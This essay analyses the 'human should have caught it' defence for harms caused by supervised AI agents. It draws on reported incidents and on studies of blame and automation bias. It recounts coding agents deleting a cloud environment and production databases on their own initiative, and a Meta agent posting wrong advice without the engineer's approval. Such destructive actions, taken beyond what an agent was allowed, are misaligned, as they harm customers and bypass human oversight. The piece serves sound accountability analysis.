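# "The human should have caught it": responsibility for the errors of supervised AI agents

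## What the defence claims and who uses it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out through software tools or machines. Organisations that use agents usually have a human approve or watch what they do. When an agent causes harm, the company that built or deployed it often replies that this human should have caught the error. Companies had already used this defence for medical software, cars and aircraft. It affects who pays for the harm and whether anyone changes the product.

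Amazon gave a version of this defence in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division. The newspaper's account came from four people familiar with the matter and is described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running set-up the service depended on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of whoever was operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

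Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do in a cloud system) and argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could run into the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

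This is partly right. An engineer with the same role and no AI could have made the same deletion, and a narrower role would have blocked it whatever plan Kiro had produced. But the role only made the deletion possible. According to the newspaper, Kiro chose deletion as the way to make the change.

Nobody disputes that an outage occurred in December, that it hit AWS Cost Explorer (a tool for tracking cloud spending) in one region in mainland China, or that the engineer's permissions were too wide. The main dispute is over the cause. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving a duration of its own, and did not say in its post whether Kiro had done the deleting. A smaller dispute concerns a second incident. A senior AWS employee described both it and the December outage as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event entirely false, and a spokesperson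 then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on, and gave staff more training. The Decoder argues that these changes fit poorly with the explanation of a simple user error. That inference seems a little hasty, since a careful company also adds safeguards after human mistakes, and Amazon says it reviews every incident in this way. The change is better evidence that AWS, unlike an individual engineer, had the power to require a second approval.

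### The argument and the parties

"User error" is a conclusion. To get there from the fact that a human was supervising, the defence needs four premises:

1. A human had the task of checking what the AI system did.
2. That human could have detected the error and stopped it.
3. A reasonable person in that position would have done so.
4. The failure therefore belongs to that human, and it excuses others wholly or in part.

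The last of these combines two claims, that the human was at fault and that the company was not. The second does not follow from the first, because a human can be at fault for missing an error while the company that wrote the software, or the one that organised the review, is also at fault. Anyone who wants the defence to clear a company completely has to argue for the second claim separately.

These disputes usually involve the same four parties. The developer builds the AI system or the model inside it. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital, bank or cloud company, that uses the system and sets the conditions of review. The reviewer is anyone whose job is to check, approve or supervise what the system does. The injured person suffers the harm and may never have heard of the system.

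In the Kiro outage, Amazon was both developer and deployer, and the engineer was the closest to a reviewer. The people harmed were Cost Explorer's users, though Amazon says none of them contacted it about the outage. To those users, a mistake by an Amazon engineer is still Amazon's mistake. Saying the cause was "not AI" protects Kiro as a product, because Amazon also sells it to other companies.

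### Recommending, acting and watching

A tool that only recommends causes harm only when a human acts on its recommendation, so there is always a human decision to examine. An agent can cause harm without such a decision. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the example of a customer-support agent that automatically checks an account, resets the password and writes to the customer. If that goes wrong, a supervising human has at most failed to step in.

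Kiro can leave the decision to an engineer or act on its own. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes how the team that runs Kiro's own servers uses it to investigate alarms. Nearly 97% of the agent's tool calls in this work only read data. When one alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes. The on-call engineer read them and typed a one-sentence decision. If that decision had been bad, the engineer could have been criticised for it, whereas in December, according to the newspaper, Kiro made the change itself.

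When an agent does act, a human can supervise it in one of two ways. A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can step in. *Autopilot*, a page of Kiro's documentation, describes a mode close to each. In Supervised mode, the agent pauses after each turn in which it has edited files, and the user accepts or rejects the edits. In Autopilot mode, the default, edits apply at once, and the user can inspect them afterwards, undo them or interrupt the agent. In both modes, Kiro asks before running a command (a typed instruction that the computer executes directly) unless the user has put that command on a trusted list. One person can therefore be in the loop for commands and on the loop for edits in the same session.

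Being on the loop helps little when the harm is quick and hard to reverse. Kiro's undo function restores files on the user's own machine, but it would not bring back a deleted cloud environment. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another company's coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the entire production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Few people could have noticed and stopped it in that time.

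Neither position determines how much the agent is able to do. Kiro's *Privacy and security* states that its two modes give the agent the same capabilities: "The difference is the review workflow, not the underlying permissions". Setting permissions happens beforehand and limits the worst that can happen. It may fall to an administrator whom the reviewer never meets. Reviewing means judging particular actions as the agent proposes or takes them. A person can do one of these jobs well and the other badly, and "user error" covers both. Amazon described a role with too much access, which is an error in setting permissions and does not show that anyone looked at the deletion and let it through.

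### The premises applied to the outage

With no second approval required, the only person who could have had the task of checking was the engineer running Kiro. Amazon said that Kiro asks before any action by default, which would give that engineer the task. The documentation from May and August 2026 is consistent with this for commands but not for file edits, which Autopilot applies without asking. Deleting a cloud environment ordinarily takes a command, so Amazon is probably right about the deletion, provided that the defaults were the same in December and nobody had switched them off. The senior AWS employee's account was that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention.

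Whether the engineer could have stopped the deletion depends on whether Kiro showed a prompt first, which neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources said. If it did, and the prompt clearly stated what would be deleted, the engineer could easily have refused. If there was no prompt, the engineer's chance to prevent the deletion came earlier, when choosing what the agent could do without asking. An engineer who did not know that the role's permissions were too broad might also have assumed that the system would refuse a destructive command.

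The employee called the outage "foreseeable", which bears on what a reasonable person would have done. If engineers could foresee such an outage, so could the managers who let them work without a second approval. Those managers were also pressing staff to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports a company goal of 80 percent weekly use, with leadership tracking adoption closely. The engineer may still have been careless, but it is hard to see how that would excuse AWS, which controlled both the approval rules and the system of roles. The public facts support a narrower claim than Amazon's, namely that somebody at Amazon gave a role too much access and that Kiro, or the engineer through Kiro, then used it.

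### Who raises it against whom

Developers raise the defence against deployers and users, often before anything has gone wrong. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, Amazon tells users, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro". On the same page, Amazon warns that a request to "optimize" a customer's cloud servers might shut down running ones. The warning helps Amazon against a user who ignored it, but it also shows that Amazon foresaw the error. The responsible-AI policy of AWS (2025) is broader and makes customers and their end users responsible for all decisions and actions based on its AI services. Such terms can assign the task of checking, but they cannot make an error detectable to the person who checks.

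Developers do not always leave the checking to a human. In August 2026 Anthropic told users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that they were responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. By November, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started by default in a mode where a separate model, in Anthropic's words, "reviews actions instead of you" and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Users can still write rules that require their approval for certain actions. But when the separate model lets an action through, it is hard to say that any human had the task of checking it.

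Vendors use the defence against customers through contracts. According to Clifford Chance, many technology agreements leave the customer with the risk of an agent's actions, and suppliers typically provide the software "as is". A vendor can use the defence even if it did not build the AI. *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, Morgan Lewis, gives the hypothetical example of a vendor that delivers an AI-generated market analysis. The vendor may resist liability if the customer acted on the analysis without the human review that their agreement required. This is a comparatively strong form of the defence because the customer agreed to check the analysis and did not, although the review might not have exposed the mistake.

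Deployers raise this defence against their own employees. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said in The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", and that the incident would not have happened had the engineer who acted on the advice "known better, or did other checks".

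Clayton had a point about that employee. The answer was labelled in its footer as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. But Clayton treated a reader of the forum as the reviewer. The engineer who had asked for the analysis was the person in a position to approve the post, and the agent bypassed that engineer. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and the term fits here at least in part.

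The same month, after a run of outages on its retail website, Amazon offered a more modest version of the defence that left part of the responsibility with the deployer. It said one outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error and denied that AI was the cause, but this time it added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. According to press reports cited by Nolan (2026) in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Amazon's internal documents at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

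Sometimes the human agrees with the charge. Alexey Grigorev, the coder in Nolan's title, let Claude Code make and execute changes to a website from start to finish. A set-up mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as something it could safely delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. He was both deployer and reviewer, and he had chosen how much the agent could do on its own, so the premises about the human are much easier to accept in his case than in the Meta employee's.

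### "The AI did it"

The opposite excuse, "the AI did it", blames the machine and implies that no human is at fault, whereas the defence blames a particular human. Amazon explicitly rejected that opposite excuse when it said "not AI". If people accept either excuse, the developer and the deployer escape blame. Whatever its legal standing, "the AI did it" also leaves an injured person with nobody to claim from, since an AI system has no money of its own.

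In practice people mix the two. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that an agent hit a mismatch in its login credentials during a routine task and decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the volume was hosted by Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider. Crane also faulted Railway for carrying out such a deletion without a confirmation step. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that a "rogue customer AI" had held an access token with full permissions, a phrase that blames both the machine and PocketOS. Cooper also acknowledged that the agent had reached an old part of Railway's interface that lacked the usual delay on deletions, and said that Railway had since fixed it. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. By Crane's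 account the episode lasted 30 hours, and it affected car-rental companies that had no say in the token, the missing delay or the choice of agent.

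## When a person deserves blame for missing an error

Calling a reviewer "responsible" for an AI agent's mistake can mean four things: that checking was the reviewer's task, that the reviewer owes an explanation of what happened, that the reviewer deserves blame for it, or that the reviewer is liable, meaning the law requires them to pay compensation or a penalty. The defence that "the human should have caught it" depends on blame, but the evidence that companies offer often shows only that somebody had the task of checking.

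A person can review a case carefully and still miss an error, as an invented example shows. A city benefits office uses an AI agent to propose which housing payments to stop, and a caseworker must approve each proposal. The agent confuses two tenants who have the same name and proposes stopping the wrong one's payments. The caseworker, Ben, reads the file carefully, but it contains only the agent's own summary, which is internally consistent. He approves the proposal, and the tenant loses her flat.

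Ben's task was to check the decision, and because he approved it, he also owes the tenant an explanation. He can give her one by telling her what he saw and why it looked right. If his account is true, it is hard to say what he should have done differently, so he doesn't seem to deserve blame. He or the office may still have to pay, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

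*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls the duty to explain "answerability" and distinguishes it from blame. Someone who has to answer for a harm may offer a justification, which shows that the conduct was not faulty, or an excuse, which admits a fault but shows that blame would be unfair. Ben has an excuse, because stopping the payments was wrong but he had no way of knowing it.

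### Control, knowledge and a fair opportunity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if they had enough control over the action and knew enough about it. For reviewers, a useful third condition is a fair opportunity to act, which many philosophers would treat as part of control. A caseworker with a reject button and a complete file has formal control and access to the information, but with eight seconds to decide, has no fair opportunity to use either.

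Control comes in degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from computer science to describe the human reviewer as an outside source that a program consults at certain points. The paper counts a consultation as real only if different human answers could lead the program to different results, not counting stopping. If the human can only stop the program, the paper calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring". Its example is a route planner that offers a driver a single route to take or ignore. By contrast, a planner that asks when and why the driver is travelling, and revises its suggestion after each answer, gives the driver a real part in the result.

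Ben's approve-or-reject screen is trivial monitoring in this sense. But a person can deserve blame for something just because they could have stopped it. Ben could have saved the tenant's flat by pressing "reject", but he had no reason to.

That makes knowledge the harder condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, John presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance excuses him unless it is his own fault, as it might be if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they are about to do. A reviewer commits a similar act by skipping the training or never opening the detailed view.

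Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of what makes ignorance culpable. Volitionists hold that people are culpable only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Volitionism has a drastic consequence, which some of its defenders accept. If a person did not realise that he should have informed himself, he is culpable for that ignorance only if it also has a culpable origin, and so on back to something he did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, a reviewer who has clicked "approve" out of habit for months would nearly always escape blame.

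Most philosophers think that argument is flawed. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that it relies on too narrow an idea of control and proposes one based on a person's capacities. On such views, people can be culpable for missing something they could and should have noticed, even if it never occurred to them to look. This is closer to how people ordinarily judge carelessness. It also makes blame depend on what a reviewer in that job could actually notice, which can be judged partly from measured detection rates.

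The principle that "ought implies can", often associated with Immanuel Kant, applies the same idea to duties, holding that a person has a duty to do something only if they can do it. If nobody in Ben's position could have detected the mix-up, Ben had no duty to detect it, whatever his job description lists. He still had duties he could fulfil, such as reading the file and telling someone if the files were too thin to check.

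### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Few people would excuse a driver who fell asleep and failed to brake, because the driver could have stopped on first feeling tired. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that a person who does not meet the conditions for responsibility at the time of an act can still be derivatively responsible for it if they met those conditions at some suitable earlier time. Companies can use tracing against a reviewer who had no real chance of catching an error, by arguing that the reviewer skipped the training or freely accepted the job.

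The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised a well-known difficulty for tracing. In many cases where tracing looks plausible, the person did not meet the knowledge condition at the earlier time either. For example, someone who takes a reviewing job in March can't foresee a particular eviction in October. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe, 2018) argues that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes the difficulty much smaller.

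Whether a person deserves blame depends a lot on how specific their foresight has to be. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen exactly the kind of event that followed, while others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, accept more general foresight. The more general requirement seems right for skipped training. A caseworker who skips a session on how the agent matches names can foresee that some wrong proposals will get through as a result, without knowing which.

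Taking the job is a weaker reason to blame Ben. People usually learn how little they can check only after they have started, and by then they may depend on the wage. Anyone who blames Ben for taking the job should also blame the manager who chose what his screen would show, since the manager probably had more information and more options.

### Three caseworkers approve the same proposal

Suppose the proposal could have reached any of three caseworkers, and each would have approved it. Ana's version of the file includes the two tenants' dates of birth, which don't match, but she approves the proposal without opening the file. Ben has only the agent's summary, which he reads before approving. Carla has the same summary and approves the proposal even though she has known for months that nobody could find an error from that summary.

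The defence fits Ana better than any other reviewer. She could have opened the file, the mismatch was visible in it, and she didn't know about it because she hadn't looked. Only a strict volitionist would hesitate to blame her, and only if it had not occurred to Ana that she should look.

If Ana's file were as thin as Ben's, she would have been just as careless, but opening it would have made no difference. She would still deserve criticism for neglecting her job, but it would be much harder to say that the eviction was her fault. A log would show that she never opened the file in either case, so anyone using it to blame her for the eviction also needs to establish what she would have seen.

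Ben's excuse holds as long as he has no reason to be suspicious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an action is wrong can deserve blame for going ahead, even if their uncertainty is not their fault. He appeals to a principle of restraint when an action might cause harm. Once Ben notices that he has nothing to compare the summary with, he is close to Carla's position.

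Carla knows that this proposal may be mistaken, and that her signature will lead the office, and perhaps a court, to believe that somebody checked it. She is to blame at least for that false assurance. Being unable to find the error would not excuse her, because she could have declined to certify that she had looked for one.

If she had refused to sign, she might have lost her job, and the office could have passed her queue to someone more compliant, leaving the tenant no better off. These considerations reduce her blame but don't remove it. She also had less risky options. She could have written to her manager that she couldn't check the proposals from the files, marked her approvals as unverified, or refused only the proposals that could leave someone without a home. Since the agent was proposing to stop payments, delay would mostly have cost the office money. She probably owed at least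 a written objection, and it would have been reasonable to expect her to refuse in the worst cases unless she was in real danger of losing her livelihood.

Baum and colleagues argue that a system should not be deployed until people can genuinely oversee it. Carla had no power to delay deployment, but her managers did. If she had warned them and they had told her to carry on signing, most of the blame would have shifted to them.

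### Harm with nobody to blame

In Ben's version of the case, an innocent tenant has lost her home and the person who approved the decision doesn't deserve blame. If the office and the developer also took reasonable care, it may seem that nobody deserves blame. This is the "responsibility gap", a term from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

The philosopher Andreas Matthias began with the usual rule that the operator is responsible for a machine while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility by starting it. The rule no longer works when a machine keeps learning in use. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a business meeting. Neither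 the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted that behaviour, so Matthias thought it unjust to hold either responsible.

Matthias considered adding a human checker but dismissed the idea in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, because the machine was meant for places without an expert. If every machine could have an expert, he wrote, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Organisations have since started paying for both because a quick review costs less than having an expert do the work, but they save money only if the reviewer does less than the expert would have done. Matthias also thought supervision was impossible where a machine has information that its operator lacks, which is Ben's problem, or acts too fast for a human to control.

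Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not predict or control that choice, and may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it out did not control the choice either. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in a just war.

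Sparrow accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected the speed of combat to eventually remove humans from the decision. He also saw that approval might not be enough. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile, and Sparrow asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking is wrong. Ben relies on the agent's summary in much the same way.

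One reply is that Matthias and Sparrow require too much foresight for blame. A developer can't predict which tenant an agent will confuse with another, but can predict that agents sometimes confuse people. If general foresight is enough to blame a reviewer who skips training, it should be enough to blame a developer who releases a system without testing how it matches names. On this view, many apparent responsibility gaps disappear once somebody examines the earlier decisions. Some would remain, because even a careful developer can miss an unusual failure.

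*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create responsibility gaps and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias described an ordinary accident in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. That is harder to accept when the loss is a tenant's home, at least if the tenant receives nothing.

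Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems tend to produce an abundance of responsibility. In their view, the overseer and the provider can each be fully responsible for the same harm, and holding one responsible does not reduce the responsibility of the other.

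These last two replies identify someone who must answer for the error, but they don't show that anyone deserves blame for it. Matthias said he would mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is. Even if the tenant has nobody to blame, an official might still have to explain the decision and an office might have to compensate her. Matthias later stressed the power of companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

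### Blame that lands on the wrong person

The moral crumple zone, a term that partly fitted the Meta employee, is a different failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nonetheless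 blamed "human error". The presidential commission also found systemic problems, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

The operators' actions made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. She objects that they received blame out of proportion to their control, while the people who designed the control room and ran the plant received too little. Drawing on the study of disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents usually have several contributing causes, and that many current approaches to AI safety end up passing responsibility to front-line developers or end users.

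Operators do not always become crumple zones. Elish contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, where the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. The public is more likely to blame an operator right after a dramatic event, before anyone has examined the design.

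A responsibility gap arises when nobody can properly be blamed for a harm, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame falls on the wrong person. A remedy for one can cause the other. An organisation worried about a gap may make a named person responsible for every automated decision, but if that person works from a screen like Ben's, the organisation has created a crumple zone. Writers on medical AI use the term "liability sink" for this worry. People can also use the term "crumple zone" to excuse someone who deserves blame. It does not fit Ana when she has the full file, because she could easily have prevented the harm and didn't.

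### Why hold reviewers responsible anyway

There is still a serious case for holding reviewers responsible even where their control was limited, because their role gives them a duty to guard against harm. A surgeon has such a duty in the operating theatre because of the job, without a separate agreement with each patient. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher Antony Duff's principle that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against. A caseworker who approves ending a tenant's payments has such a duty. If reviewers could drop it whenever the work became difficult, the tenant would lose a protection she had reason to expect.

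Reviewers have also accepted authority. Ben can stop a decision that the tenant cannot, and other people rely on him to use that power. In Matthias's ordinary case, the operator accepts responsibility by starting the machine, and signing an approval is at least as clear an act. But what a person accepts depends on what they know about the job. Champagne and Tonkens had in mind someone of high standing, who could presumably decline the job, which few caseworkers can do.

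The injured person also needs somebody to answer for the error. Sparrow argued that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A tenant facing eviction has a similar claim. If she is told only that "the system decided", she has nobody to question. Ben can tell her which information he had, and that may be how she discovers the mix-up.

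These arguments show that a reviewer should usually have to answer for a missed error, but they justify blame only if the reviewer had enough control, knowledge and opportunity to catch it. Punishing Ben might satisfy the tenant for a while, but it would not tell her what really happened, and it could discourage him from telling her.

### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility is a poor guide to whether they deserve blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how that sense changes when an AI system restricts what an overseer can do. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online, each of whom monitored a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble and a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant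 had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could select any of six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever any participant chose. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

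Participants with a single option felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. The single-option group also made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos, while cutting six options to four or two brought no significant improvement. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejecting seemed a "pseudo-choice" because it could not resolve the situation.

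Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The abstract also reports no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody could have prevented the crash in the tenth video, so by the control condition nobody deserved blame for it, and people with several options still felt more responsible than people with one. Their sense of responsibility depended on the choice they appeared to have, perhaps because they suspected that another button would have worked. A company could therefore make reviewers feel responsible by giving them more buttons, without giving them more power to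 prevent harm.

The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The study's questions also didn't cover the organisation that had deployed the drone, which would be an obvious candidate for blame in a real workplace.

### What an overseer can owe before the agent acts

So far the reviewer has judged an agent's actions one at a time. Baum and colleagues think this cannot be enough for agents that take many small steps. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and a person who looks only at the overall pattern may discover a harm too late. They propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets the conditions for the agent's work before it starts.

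Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She first writes down what the agent is for, what it may do without asking, which considerations matter (such as confidentiality or the supervision of students), and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what it did and revises these instructions. Suppose the agent has declined so many meetings that a student has gone without supervision. On their account, whether she deserves blame depends on whether her instructions gave supervision the weight her role required and whether she inspected the results often enough, not on whether she foresaw each refusal.

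If she neglected either task, she may deserve blame. If she did both well and the technology failed to follow her instructions, the provider must answer for the failure. If harm occurs even though everyone took proper care, she still owes the student an explanation but does not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with strict liability offences, which do not require proof of intention or negligence.

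The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The research leader may have had no opportunity at the moment of harm, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harm of that type. This reply resembles tracing, except that it doesn't require her to have done anything wrong earlier. It is persuasive as a basis for a duty to explain, but would be much less persuasive as a basis for blame.

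The account fits people who control the conditions under which an agent works. Alexey Grigorev had that control when he let a coding agent change his website and removed the safety checks himself. An employee who receives a queue of proposals usually has much less. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may limit what the overseer can write into the instructions, and that an organisation can keep careful records of oversight that changes nothing. They also judge that current agents do not meet the technical requirements of their scheme. Ben could still ask for dates of birth in every file and for a rule that sends uncertain matches to a human. If the office refused, the office, not Ben, would have to explain why.

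## How often reviewers catch an AI system's errors

Ben, the caseworker in the invented example, could not have found the error from his file. Many reviewers have better files, and the defence assumes that they will find a mistake if they look for it. Researchers have tested this assumption, mostly in medicine, by giving people automated advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

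People miss these errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. Their attention also declines, since people who watch for something rare tend to miss more of it the longer they watch, and a reliable system rarely fails. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs may read less carefully than on the first day, even without trusting the system more.

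### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had actually supplied the suggestions, each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

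Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures don't establish the catch rate in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. It isn't clear whether the high error rate raised or lowered the catch rate. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every few cases might become suspicious, whereas in a clinic they could go much longer without seeing one. The figures also compare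 wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap comes from the help the right ones gave. Radiologists with no suggestion might have scored somewhere in between.

Experience seems to protect people better on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. A study of nine readers is weak evidence that experts are safe from wrong advice, but it counts against assuming that everyone gives in to it.

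In these experiments the system pointed to something that was wrong. Reviewers also have to notice what the system has left out, and an eye-tracking study of such omissions is more troubling for the defence. Sánchez describes how ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly.

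So most of these cancers were visible to the same readers who then missed them, and in one sense the readers could have caught the errors. But they were much less likely to do so once they had the AI, so whoever decides to introduce such a system changes the odds of detection before a reviewer sees any cases. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

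*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, found the same effect outside medicine. Eighty students did simulated flying tasks in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

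The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Blind faith doesn't fully explain this, because the students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it detected about 81% of events, when it detected 94%, yet they still relied on it for much of their monitoring.

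### Doctors and language models

Advice from a language model comes as fluent prose, which is often harder to check than a mark on an image. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. For half the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course was not enough to prevent this, but we can't tell from the trial whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

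In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong support made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*). Warnings may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable.

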